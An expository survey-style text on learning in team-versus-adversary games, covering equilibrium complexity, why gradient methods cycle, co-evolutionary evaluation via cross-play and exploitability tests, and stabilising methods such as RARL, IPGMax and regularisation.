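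*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) gives an exact worst case for how much a team can lose by lacking a shared coin. With n players, counting the adversary, and m actions each, the shared-coin value is at most m^(n−2) times the team-maxmin value. For two guards, an intruder and two doors, that limit is a factor of 2, and this game reaches it. The loss grows quickly with the size of the team. Three guards and ten doors would guarantee 1/10 with a shared draw and 1/1,000 without one. The paper also shows that the worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the team-maxmin equilibrium, even with three players and two actions each. The corner where the guards got stuck is an example, since their payoff there is zero.

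Teammates may be able to share a source of randomness easily. Farina points out that if they agree on a plan in advance, they can use a common clock to seed the same random number generator, without communicating during play. But a clock gives the team no protection if the adversary can also read it, and a team trained under the standard Dec-POMDP model has no such signal unless the designer adds one.

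### How hard is an equilibrium to find?

Gradient play may be the wrong algorithm for finding an equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium, and complexity theorists study whether any algorithm could find one quickly. They state their results in terms of three classes of search problem.

PPAD contains problems that amount to following a path through an enormous graph from a known start to an unknown end. PLS contains local search problems, which amount to moving to a better neighbour until there is none. CLS contains the problems that belong to both. A problem is "hard" for a class if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for the whole class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, recall that finding a point where gradient descent on a smooth function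 stops is hard for CLS. Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for all of CLS, let alone for PPAD.

Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2023), in *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium between two teams is CLS-hard. Work since then has filled in most of the picture, which Anagnostides and colleagues set out in their 2026 paper:

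| Sides | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Precision at which this holds |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time | Exact |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small error |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | Error shrinking only polynomially |

*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) showed that the middle row applies even to the smallest case, two teammates against one adversary. The two-guards game also has two teammates and one adversary, but it is far too simple to be hard to solve.

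The last column matters more in practice than the names of the classes. Assuming CLS is as hard as it seems, CLS-hardness rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of precision, but not slower ones that are good enough for rough answers. For a related family of games with several adversaries who don't interact with each other, *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) gives a gradient-descent algorithm whose running time grows only as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. Halving the error takes four times the work, which is practical if an error of a few percent is acceptable.

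Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when each side has two or more players, no algorithm can achieve even that in every game in time polynomial in both 1/ε and the size of the game, unless P = PPAD. They suggest that this explains the failures of learning algorithms described below. It is still unknown whether a fixed, coarse error is easier to reach.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni's result covers a more general problem, in which one side adjusts many numbers to raise a smooth function and the other adjusts different numbers to lower it. They explain that ordinary gradient descent has a *potential*, the function value itself, which falls until the search stops, whereas the two-sided version has no such quantity. This fits the common experience that training goes in circles. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) and work by Anagnostides and colleagues independently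 extended the hardness result to quadratic functions, which are about the simplest for which the problem could be hard. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that any algorithm that can only look up the function's values and gradients, as gradient-based training does, needs a number of look-ups exponential in 1/ε or in the number of variables.

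The hardness proofs build special games that encode logic circuits, so they do not show that a particular battle in SMAC is hard. A robot team also does not need a certified equilibrium if its policy is good enough. The results do rule out an update rule that is guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently in every team game. They apply to teammates who randomise independently. In a game given as a payoff table, a team with a shared source of randomness can find its best strategy by linear programming, although the table grows exponentially with the number of teammates.

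### A game that defeats four standard methods

Hardness results still allow an algorithm to converge slowly, but Kalogiannis and colleagues give an example in which four common methods almost never converge: gradient descent-ascent (the gradient play used above), its optimistic variant, extra-gradient and optimistic multiplicative weights.

Their example, generalised matching pennies, has two teams of two. All four players choose heads or tails independently. If teammates make the same choice on both teams, the teams play ordinary matching pennies, in which team A wins 1 from team B when the teams match and loses 1 when they differ. If teammates make the same choice on only one team, that team wins ω from the other, where ω is between 0 and 1. If teammates differ on both teams, nobody wins anything. The only Nash equilibrium is for all four players to toss fair coins, so the game has no bad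 equilibrium in which play can get stuck.

The calculation from the two-guards game carries over. Let u be the sum of team A's leanings towards heads and v the sum of team B's. Gradient play gives

du/dt = 2ωu + 2v, dv/dt = −2u + 2ωv,

with eigenvalues 2ω ± 2i. The chase between the teams supplies the rotation, and the reward for agreeing with a teammate supplies the outward push. If ω were zero, play would circle.

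Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that with small enough step sizes, a random starting point has zero probability of leading any of the four methods to converge. The step size must be below ¼ for gradient descent-ascent and below ω/2 for extra-gradient, with similar limits for the other two. They also prove a broader result for gradient descent-ascent alone, which covers any two-team zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which every player uses all its actions, provided the equilibrium is not "weakly stable". In a weakly stable equilibrium, forcing one player to commit to a single action leaves its teammates indifferent between theirs. The fair-coin equilibrium is not weakly stable, because a player whose teammate always plays heads will want to play heads too. In almost all games, mixed equilibria are not weakly stable.

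Averaging the four methods' policies doesn't solve the problem either. In experiments on a modified version of the game, Kalogiannis and colleagues found that the average policies settled, but at points that were not equilibria.

These theorems assume that every player knows its exact gradient and adjusts its probabilities directly. They don't settle what happens in games with a good equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and gradient play can converge to such an equilibrium. Training can also succeed in games between teams of networks. In another of the paper's examples, two generators learn to imitate a mixture of two bell curves while two discriminators try to distinguish their output from real samples. Gradient descent-ascent fails there, but the optimistic and extra-gradient methods succeed.

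### A stabiliser from control theory

Engineers face a similar problem when they want to hold a machine at an unstable balance point whose location they don't know. One solution is to keep a slow-moving estimate of the balance point and pull the machine towards it. Kalogiannis and colleagues adapted this idea to learning. Let z hold all the players' probabilities, g(z) their gradients, θ the slow estimate and η the step size. The simplest version of their method repeats

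z ← z + η[g(z) + k(z − θ)]

θ ← θ + ηp(z − θ),

with k negative and p small and positive, and moves any invalid probabilities back into range. The first update follows the gradient while pulling z towards the estimate, and the second lets the estimate trail after z. Once play comes to rest, z equals θ and the correction vanishes, so the method adds no false resting points. Each player needs only its own gradient and its own part of the estimate.

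The guarantee is local and depends on the eigenvalues ρ at the equilibrium, none of which may be zero. Among those with a positive real part, the largest Re(ρ) must be less than the smallest |ρ|²/Re(ρ), and −k must lie between the two. In the two-guards game these limits are ½ and 4, so k = −1 satisfies the condition. With p = 0.3 and a step size of 0.1, the slowest deviation from fair coins then shrinks by about 1.4% per step. Generalised matching pennies meets the condition for every ω.

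The condition fails whenever some deviation grows without rotating, because the two limits then coincide or cross. Kalogiannis and colleagues also prove that matrix versions of k and p work at any equilibrium with no zero eigenvalue. But choosing the matrices may require knowing the equilibrium in advance, and the players may no longer be able to update separately. The method doesn't help identify which equilibrium is worth stabilising, and the paper's experiments use small games and small networks, so its value for large teams is unknown.

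### Cycles in continuous control

The games so far have a handful of discrete choices, but robots usually choose continuous quantities such as forces. The standard theoretical test case for continuous choices is the linear-quadratic game, in which several controllers act on a shared system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and their inputs. Each controller tries to minimize a cost that is quadratic in the state and in its own input, and its policy is a matrix that multiplies the state to produce that input.

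With one controller, policy gradient converges to the best policy. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that this guarantee fails when several controllers have different costs. Every point where all the gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium, so players cannot get stuck at a point that isn't one. But an equilibrium can be a saddle of the learning process, attracting play from some directions and repelling it in others. In that case, players who start at random near the equilibrium almost surely fail to converge to it, however small their steps. In simulations, such players ended up on stable cycles, and the average policy along a cycle was not an equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues found these games easy to generate, which suggests that they are not rare.

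Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) prove in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* that suitable policy-gradient methods converge when two controllers have exactly opposite costs, so direct opposition between the players does not explain the failure. These methods use a kind of nested update discussed later. A squad with a hijacked member pursuing its own goal looks more like the first case, where policy gradient failed. Both papers rely on linear systems, so they show what policy gradient can do, but not how often it does so with deep networks.

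### Limits on every method

Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proves that no "reasonable" algorithm can avoid all these failures in every game. A reasonable algorithm meets two modest requirements: it stops only where every player's gradient is zero, and it avoids *strict maxima*, points where every player's loss is at a local peak, so that each could do better by moving in any direction.

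Letcher then constructs a smooth two-player game whose only point with zero gradients is a strict maximum. The players' interaction is zero-sum, but each also has a private loss that becomes huge if the parameters grow too large. A reasonable algorithm won't stop at the maximum, so it must either cycle or let the parameters grow to infinity, where both players do as badly as possible. Adding a good resting point need not help, because Letcher can make the set of starting points that lead to it as small as desired.

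A purely zero-sum example shows how cycling comes about. Player 1 controls x and wants to minimise

xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4,

while player 2 controls y and wants to maximise it. Near the origin, the squared terms push both players outward. Far away, the fourth powers push them back, and the xy term keeps them rotating in between. Letcher proves that simultaneous and alternating gradient descent, extra-gradient, optimistic methods and several methods that anticipate the opponent's next update almost surely never settle in this game when their learning rates are small.

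The theorem relies on specially constructed games in which each player has one parameter. Letcher leaves open whether cycles arise in the high-dimensional games that practitioners care about, such as multi-agent reinforcement learning, where good resting points with large regions of attraction may be common.

Another obstacle comes from the shape of the set of equilibria. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that in some games no continuous learning rule can converge to the Nash equilibria from every starting point. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that the proof uses the strictest notion of convergence and a degenerate game (one with special ties in its payoffs). *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar obstacle in quadratic zero-sum games that remains when the payoffs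 change slightly. It concerns points where no player can improve by a small move. In the paper's example, which has three variables on each side, these points form a closed loop plus one isolated point. A learning rule that leaves all of these points fixed and steadily draws every other point towards them would have to shrink a solid cube onto a set containing the loop without moving the loop. No continuous rule can do that, for the same reason that nobody can shrink a drumhead onto its rim without tearing it.

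The barrier covers gradient descent-ascent, extra-gradient, optimistic and momentum methods when they use exact gradients. It does not cover randomised methods, so it does not directly apply to deep reinforcement learning, which estimates gradients from sampled episodes. It also does not rule out a method that converges to one chosen equilibrium instead of treating all equilibria as resting points.

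With a single learner and a fixed loss, gradient descent with small enough steps lowers the loss at every update until learning stops, so anyone watching the training run can use the loss to measure progress. Letcher also concludes that, in the games he constructs, no reasonable algorithm that keeps its parameters bounded has such a measure. Any continuous quantity computed from the players' current parameters must at some point rise, or stay constant while the parameters are still changing.

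## How can progress be told from going in circles?

The team's win rate against its current adversary, the obvious alternative to a loss, is not a reliable measure of progress because both sides are changing. If both improve equally, the win rate stays near one half. It also averages one half if neither side improves and they chase each other through the same few strategies. This happens to the guards with a shared coin, whose score of ½ + 2ac averages ½ over every lap. A rising win rate can mean either that the team has improved or that the adversary has got worse.

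Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s with competitive co-evolution, in which two populations of programs play each other and the algorithm copies the winners on each side with small random changes. They call the problem the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

### Replaying old opponents

Cliff and Miller's 1995 remedy was to save the best individual of every generation and later play it against the best opponents from earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), extended the test to opponents from all generations, including later ones. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to save copies of both policies, called checkpoints, at intervals and play every team checkpoint against every adversary checkpoint, which is a form of *cross-play*.

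Here are two invented examples, which give the team's win rate in percent. The first shows steady progress on both sides:

| | Early adversary | Middle adversary | Late adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Middle team | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Late team | 90 | 70 | 50 |

The second shows a cycle:

| | Early adversary | Middle adversary | Late adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 50 | 10 | 90 |
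| Middle team | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Late team | 10 | 90 | 50 |

The training run shows only the diagonal, which is 50, 50, 50 in both tables. Testing each checkpoint against the previous opponent doesn't distinguish progress from cycling either, because the middle team beats the early adversary in both tables, and by more in the cycle. The corner entries do distinguish them, since the late team wins 90% of its games against the early adversary in the first table and 10% in the second.

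Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* (2004), state that two entries in such a table are comparable only if they share a player. Reading down a column shows whether the team has improved against a fixed adversary, and reading along a row shows whether the adversary has improved against a fixed team. Two diagonal entries share no player, so they can't be compared in this way.

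They also criticise Nolfi and Floreano's habit of averaging each generation's results, which hides cycles. Every row of the second table averages 50, as it would in a table where nobody had learned anything. With 100 checkpoints per side, the full table requires 10,000 pairings, but keeping only every tenth checkpoint cuts that to 100.

Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against past opponents), and global progress (against new opponents). Cross-play within a single run can reveal the first two, but detecting global progress requires opponents from outside that run.

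### Ranked and cyclic parts

Most games fall somewhere between the two tables. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-Sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi and colleagues split a game with interchangeable sides into a ranked part, in which the stronger player wins, and a cyclic part like rock-paper-scissors. A team and its adversary are not interchangeable. But if each contestant supplies one of each and plays both roles, the split comes down to writing each entry of the cross-play table as

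Jᵢⱼ = m + tᵢ + dⱼ + cᵢⱼ.

Here m is the average of the whole table, tᵢ is how far the average of row i lies above m, and dⱼ is the same for column j. These three terms make up the ranked part, where one number per policy is enough to predict every result. The remainder, cᵢⱼ, is the cyclic part, which sums to zero along every row and column. Every cᵢⱼ is zero in the first table above, and every tᵢ and dⱼ is zero in the second.

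Averaging the two tables gives a game with both progress and cycling. The three teams' average win rates are 40%, 50% and 60%, so the team is improving overall. But its win rate against the early adversary rises from 50% to 80%, then falls back to 50%.

These averages depend on which opponents are in the table. If the run had saved three near-identical copies of the early adversary, the middle team would average 62% and the late team 56%, which reverses their order.

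A team can also score well on average and still have a serious weakness. Guards who toss their own coins score ¼ + a₁a₂ + c(a₁ + a₂). Against a range of intruders whose lean c averages zero, the last term cancels out, so it is cyclic, while a₁a₂ belongs to the ranked part. Two guards who always go to door 0 therefore average ½, twice as much as guards who toss fair coins. Yet they score 0 against an intruder who always picks door 1, while the fair-coin guards still score ¼.

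In *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*, Cebra and Strang (2022) observe that competitors in most real systems can mostly be ranked, and they describe a mechanism that makes similar competitors form rankings. Consecutive checkpoints are usually similar, so a run could look like steady progress over any short stretch and still cycle over a long one. Tests should therefore include checkpoints that are far apart.

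### Cycling and forgetting in robots

Nolfi and Floreano evolved controllers for two small wheeled robots, a predator and its prey, in a simulated arena 47 cm square. The predator had a camera, while the prey was twice as fast but could sense only what was within 3–4 cm. The predator won if it touched the prey within 500 control steps, or about 50 seconds. Each side's population of 100 evolved for 100 generations against the best opponents of the previous ten.

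Averaged over ten runs, performance against opponents from all generations did not rise. Instead, both sides alternated between two kinds of strategy:

- A predator that chases catches prey that stay still.
- Prey that move fast outrun a predator that chases.
- A predator that waits catches fast prey when they come close.
- Prey that stay still are safe from a predator that waits.

In the best run, the prey began moving fast in generation 21, stopped 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. The predators discovered waiting in generation 10, dropped it 28 generations later, and returned to it in generation 57.

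The robots' sensors affected whether their strategies cycled. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240° view, both sides improved over the generations. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that a population switches strategies only when it can no longer refine its current one. Simione and Nolfi describe cycles as the most common outcome of such experiments up to then, though they report global progress in their own later work.

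Forgetting can happen without a full cycle. In another version, Nolfi and Floreano tested individuals against opponents drawn from all earlier generations. The strategies became more stable, but even in the best run, the prey went through two phases of losing to most of the predators from a few generations before.

Nolfi and Floreano argue that a cycle may not be a failure, because if no single strategy works against every opponent, the best a population can do is adapt to the current one. This is reasonable for a population that keeps adapting, but it doesn't help a team that stops learning once deployed, because the adversary can then choose its strategy last. Such a team can do better by randomising. In the cycle table, a team that picks one of its three checkpoints at random before each game wins 50% of games against every adversary, whereas each checkpoint alone wins only 10% against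 its worst opponent. Nolfi and Floreano's robots couldn't deliberately randomise, because their controllers computed wheel speeds directly from sensor readings.

### Overfitting and disengagement

A strategy can also be too narrow from the start. Cliff and Miller evolved simulated pursuers and evaders and found that both were "rather specially adapted to their opponents' current counter-strategies". Such a strategy overfits to its current opponent, meaning it wins by exploiting quirks that other opponents don't share.

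Watson and Pollack's numbers games (2001) show how players can get worse while they keep winning. A player is a pair of numbers, and higher is better. In one version, two players are compared only on the number where they are closer, and the higher one wins. So (6, 3) beats (5, 5), because their first numbers are closer and 6 is more than 5. Then (4, 4) beats (6, 3) on the second number. Each newcomer has beaten the previous champion, yet (4, 4) is worse than (5, 5) on both numbers. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, analyse two-dimensional games of this family mathematically as minimal models of rock-paper-scissors relations.

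The opposite problem arises when one side wins too easily. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) adapts another of Watson and Pollack's games, in which two populations, each of 25 strings of 100 bits, compete to have the most ones. Mutations on one side produced a one 75% of the time, compared with 50% on the other. In a typical run, every string on the favoured side beat every opponent it met during generations 150–175 and again during generations 250–500. All the strings on a side then had the same score, so selection had no differences to act on. Both populations drifted back towards the share of ones that mutation alone would produce, so even the winners got worse.

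Researchers call this disengagement. Cartlidge and Bullock prevented it by no longer giving the highest fitness to the strings that won the most. A string's fitness was 2x/λ − x²/λ², where x is its score relative to the best on its side. This function peaks at x = λ. With λ = 0.75, the fittest strings were those that won three quarters as often as their side's top scorer, and both populations kept improving.

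Policy-gradient methods can lose their signal in the same way. They typically compare each episode's total reward with an average, so they learn nothing when every episode has the same total. If a team wins 99.9% of its games and the only reward is for winning, about 90% of batches of 100 games will contain no win for the adversary. Rewards for partial success, such as SMAC's points for damage, reduce the problem. Disengagement is the easiest of these failures to spot in the ordinary win rate, which stays near 0% or 100%.

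### An attacker and a defender on a network

Hammar and Stadler (2020) applied deep reinforcement learning to network security in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, when these problems were already well known. Their game has one attacker and one defender, so neither side is a team. The attacker starts from its own computer and tries to reach a machine holding data through one of two intermediate machines.

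In each round, the attacker either scans a machine for weaknesses or uses one of four types of attack on it. Each attack adds one point to the attacker's score for that type on that machine. If the score exceeds the machine's defence against that type, the attacker takes the machine and sees its neighbours. Otherwise, the defender has a 0% to 90% chance of detecting the attack and winning the game, depending on how well it monitors the machine. The defender uses its turns to improve either defences or monitoring, without seeing how far the attacker has got.

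Hammar and Stadler first trained each side against a fixed, hand-written opponent. Learning levelled off quickly, after about 500 updates for the attacker. Both sides learned mostly deterministic policies, nearly always taking the same action in the same situation. The attacker scanned for a weakness and exploited it, while the defender learned to predict the scripted attacker's next move.

Both sides then learned at once, for 10,000 updates in each of three scenarios and with five random seeds. The win rate settled after about 1,000 updates in the two scenarios that had strong defences with a few gaps. In the third, where defences were weak everywhere, the win rate oscillated with growing amplitude, even though each side drew some of its opponents from a store of earlier policies, called an opponent pool.

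The policies that settled were now stochastic, giving several actions a substantial probability. Hammar and Stadler explain that an adaptive opponent can exploit a predictable policy, which fits the theory in the previous section. But they used the opponent pool only when both sides were learning, so facing varied opponents may also have contributed to the randomness.

The curves show the attacker's win rate in games between the two learners at the same point in training, which is the diagonal of a cross-play table. The oscillation is clear evidence of instability, but the flat curves are weaker evidence of success, because learners can also settle into failure, as the two guards in the previous section did with a score of zero.

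Later work suggests that whether attacker and defender stop having to adapt to each other depends on what the attacker can do. In *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (2021), Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues studied classifiers that detect malicious network traffic. When attackers looked for the smallest change that would avoid detection, retraining the classifier once could make most further attacks by the same method fail. The researchers doubt that this would last against attackers who can change their traffic freely, which they think real attackers can do easily. They also warn that attackers could exploit a classifier's tendency to forget old attacks. In *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt* (2023), Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues still describe the behaviour of co-evolution during a run as difficult to understand. They built a new game and a method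 of comparing algorithms to make it clearer.

### What to measure

Cross-play within one run is useful but not sufficient, as Nolfi and Floreano's results show. In their original experiment, robots tested against opponents from all earlier generations improved steadily in cross-play, while those tested only against recent opponents did not. When the best robots from both groups met, the first group did better, but by less than the cross-play results suggested. When the prey had cameras, the first group again improved more in cross-play, yet the second group tended to win the direct matches. These are only tendencies, since results varied widely between runs, but curves from different runs are still not directly comparable because each measures performance against that run's own opponents.

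A better evaluation also uses adversaries from runs with other random seeds and held-out adversaries of kinds the team never trained against. Testing against the held-out adversaries can change the results a lot, as it did for the squads that Kim and colleagues tested against unfamiliar strategies. Designers shouldn't use the held-out adversaries to choose which checkpoint to deploy, because the team would then be partly fitted to them.

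None of these opponents learned specifically to beat the finished team. An exploitability test adds one that does, by training a new adversary against the frozen team. In large games nobody knows the equilibrium value, so it is practical to report the team's score against the new adversary alongside its score against the one it trained with.

This test can reveal weaknesses that cross-play misses. Nolfi and Floreano froze the best robots from the experiments described so far and evolved new opponents against them from scratch. The new opponents reached optimal or nearly optimal performance in every case, even against robots from experiments where cross-play had shown steady progress.

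A failed attack is much harder to interpret. In a further experiment, Nolfi and Floreano put lamps and light sensors on both robots and added 13 obstacles to a larger arena. They again evolved new predators against the best prey, but in 8 out of 10 attempts even the best new predators caught the prey less than 15% of the time. The prey were less safe than this test alone suggested, since in 9 out of 10 runs the best predators that had evolved alongside them caught them at least 25% of the time. The test itself suffered from disengagement, because the new predators started with random behaviour and caught the prey so rarely that selection had little basis for favouring one predator over another.

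Evaluators can make a weak search less likely by starting some attacks from saved adversaries and rewarding partial success. They can also run the same search on a team with a known weakness to check that the search finds it. The team's lowest score across all the new and saved adversaries is the most informative, but picking the lowest of several noisy scores makes the team look weaker than it is. If a team's true win rate is 50% against each of ten adversaries and it plays 100 games against each, its lowest measured win rate will be about 42% on average. Measuring the team's score against the most damaging adversary again in new games removes this bias.

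## Does it help to take turns, slow one side down or steady the updates?

Cycles depend partly on how the two sides update, so a designer can try to prevent them by changing only the updates. One side can wait while the other learns, one side can learn faster, or both can be kept from changing too much. None of these methods requires storing old opponents.

### Taking turns

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, a method built on alternating training. The goal was for simulated robots to cope with conditions that differ from training, such as a heavier body or a slippery floor. The adversary pushes on chosen parts of the robot, such as the feet of a two-legged walker. RARL trains a single robot, but the same schedule works with a team. Freezing the opponent only postpones its changes, which come all at once when the learner's turn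 ends.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated robots, with and without an adversary. In undisturbed tests on the walker, the best policy trained with an adversary scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best policy trained without one. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the best scores were 5,444 with an adversary and 5,093 without. Scores were nearly equal on the other three robots. Policies trained with an adversary also performed better under changes in mass and friction, and against new adversaries trained to disrupt the fixed policies.

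Pinto and colleagues warn that very strong adversaries make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong one can stop the robot from ever succeeding. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, add that learning to disturb a hard-to-stabilise system is easier than learning to control it.

### When a turn goes too far

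Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that RARL can fail even with exact gradients and a system described by a single number, x. At each step, x becomes

2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w,

where u is the controller's input and w the adversary's. The controller sets u = −Kx and the adversary sets w = −Lx, so each step multiplies x by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The controller tries to minimise the sum of x² + u² − 2.07w² over time, and the adversary tries to maximise it. The last term makes the adversary pay for using force.

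Suppose the controller starts at K = −4.6 and the adversary at L = 0. The factor is 0.63, so x shrinks towards zero. On the adversary's turn, raising L towards 2.47 moves the factor towards 1 and the total cost towards infinity. The adversary therefore has no best response, and its updates make the system unstable.

Starting at K = −6.6 avoids that problem, because the adversary then has a best response, L ≈ −2.56. But the controller also drives the system towards instability on its turn, because the frozen adversary's force grows with x and the cost formula subtracts a term for that force from the controller's cost. When K reaches about −2.92, where the factor is 1, each step adds about 9.6x² to the controller's cost and subtracts 13.6x², so keeping x large lowers the total. Training to the end of a turn has taught the controller to exploit a frozen opponent instead of controlling the system.

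The remedy has two parts. The first is a starting controller that can withstand the worst disturbance. Zhang and colleagues test this with the H∞ norm, which measures how strongly the system amplifies disturbances and must be below 1. In this example, the norm is about 1.33 for K = −4.6 and 0.95 for K = −6.6. If a starting controller fails the test, they first adjust it to lower the norm.

The second part is to make the turns unequal, so that the adversary learns a full best response before the controller takes one small step. Zhang and colleagues prove that this method converges to the equilibrium controller and preserves robust stability throughout. In their simulations, simultaneous updates also often worked when the initial controller was robust, but they have no proof for this case.

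### One step for the team, a best response for the adversary

The same unequal schedule works for teams. In their 2022 paper on teams facing a single adversary, Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that an algorithm called IPGMax finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. It assumes that everyone sees the full state and that the rules are known:

1. The adversary computes a best response to the team's current policies.
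2. Each teammate takes a small step along the gradient of J for its own policy, and moves any invalid probabilities back into range. Teammates don't need to communicate.
3. After many rounds of these two steps, the algorithm keeps the team's policies from a randomly chosen round.
4. A linear program finds a matching policy for the adversary.

Because the adversary always best-responds, the team is optimizing a single function, its worst-case score min over μ of J(π, μ). This function depends only on the team's policies, so the adversary no longer makes the target move. Teammates still affect one another, but they share this objective.

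In the two-guards game, suppose each guard initially chooses door 0 with probability 0.6 and uses a step size of 0.1. While the intruder goes to door 1, this probability falls to 0.56, then 0.516, then 0.468. The intruder then switches to door 0, and the probability rises to 0.514. It keeps moving back and forth around 0.5, and smaller steps keep it closer. Simultaneous gradient play instead spirals away from the same point.

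The fourth step is necessary because a best response isn't always an equilibrium policy. When both guards toss fair coins, always choosing door 0 is a best response for the intruder, but the guards would then want to move to door 0 too. The linear program looks for a best response that gives no teammate a reason to change. Its variables λ(s, b) represent how often the adversary takes action b in state s, with later visits discounted. Its constraints are:

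- λ(s, b) can be well above zero only if b is close to a best response in state s.
- With the adversary's actions weighted by λ, no teammate can gain more than a small allowance by switching to another action in any state.
- In each state, the weights add up to at least the probability of starting there and at most 1/(1−γ).

All of these are linear because the team's policies are now fixed. The adversary's policy is then

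μ(b | s) = λ(s, b) / Σ_b′ λ(s, b′).

Suppose each guard chooses a door by flipping a fair coin, and let the intruder's weights for doors 0 and 1 be λ₀ and λ₁, which add up to 1. A guard that always went to door 0 would score λ₀/2, and one that always went to door 1 would score λ₁/2. Neither score can exceed the current ¼ (ignoring the small allowance), so both weights must be ½.

The running time depends on the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product. For five units with nine actions each, that is 45 instead of 59,049. But polynomial time can still be very long, because the prescribed number of rounds grows as 1/(1−γ)¹², which is 10²⁴ when γ = 0.99, before counting any other factor. The result does not contradict the hardness results above, which concern exponentially small errors.

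IPGMax is also not guaranteed to reach a good equilibrium. If both guards start by always choosing door 1, the intruder's best response is door 0. Both guards' gradients are then zero, so IPGMax stays there with a score of 0.

*Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removed the need to know the rules. Its agents learn from sampled episodes in which each sees only the state, its own actions and its own reward, and the number of samples is also polynomial. The adversary's objective now includes a penalty, (ν/2) Σ λ(s, b)², which discourages it from concentrating on a few states and actions. With this penalty, the adversary has a unique best response that changes gradually with the team's policy, so the linear program is no longer needed.

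In the two-guards game, suppose each guard chooses door 0 with probability ½ + a. Without the penalty, the intruder jumps to whichever door the guards visit less. With the penalty, the intruder chooses door 0 with probability ½ − a/ν, clipped to between 0 and 1. For example, when ν = 0.1 and each guard chooses door 0 with probability 0.51, the intruder chooses it with probability 0.4. With small steps, all three players then move smoothly toward choosing each door with probability ½.

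The two sides still take turns, and the adversary must run a complete learning loop before each step the team takes. Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas leave open whether simultaneous updates at two different speeds would be enough.

### A faster adversary instead of a best response

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) shows that slowing one side down is enough when there are only two players. Both update after every episode, but one has a much smaller learning rate, so the fast player comes close to a best response by the time the slow one has moved noticeably. The slow player's policies are then provably close to equilibrium on average over training, although not necessarily at the end.

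The guarantee covers only the slow player, so a designer who wants a robust defender should make the defender slow. To reach an error of ε, the slow player's learning rate scales as ε^10.5 and the fast player's as ε⁶. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires the fast player to learn about 32,000 times faster. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents, so smaller ratios may work.

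The two-guards game shows what can change with a team. If the intruder learns k times faster than the guards, the equations from earlier become

ds/dt = s + 2c, dc/dt = −ks,

where s is the sum of the guards' leanings towards door 0 and c is the intruder's leaning. The eigenvalues solve λ² − λ + 2k = 0. For any k above ⅛ their real part is ½, so even a very fast intruder does not make the fair-coin equilibrium attract play.

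However, speed does keep the guards close to it. A fast intruder soon reaches a probability of 0 or 1 and can't go further, and it turns back before the guards have moved much. With very small steps, play settles into the following loops:

| Intruder's speed relative to the guards | Range of each guard's probability of door 0 | Lowest guaranteed score during the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.07 |
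| 16 times | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 100 times | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Exact best response | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The guards' range shrinks roughly as 1/√k, while the intruder keeps swinging fully between the doors. At equal speeds, the guards swing so far that they get stuck at one door, as in the earlier run. A faster adversary therefore makes the guards' policy safer, but training still doesn't converge. BATPAL, a method covered in the next section, also uses unequal learning rates.

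### Pulling both sides towards a reference policy

*Regularisation* adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. For the guards and the intruder, the simplest choice is to subtract (τ/2) times the square of each player's leaning from its score, which pulls everyone towards a fair coin. The equations become

ds/dt = (1 − τ)s + 2c, dc/dt = −s − τc,

and the real part of the eigenvalues becomes ½ − τ. If τ is above ½ and the steps are small, play spirals inward and settles. If the guards share a coin, any positive τ is enough.

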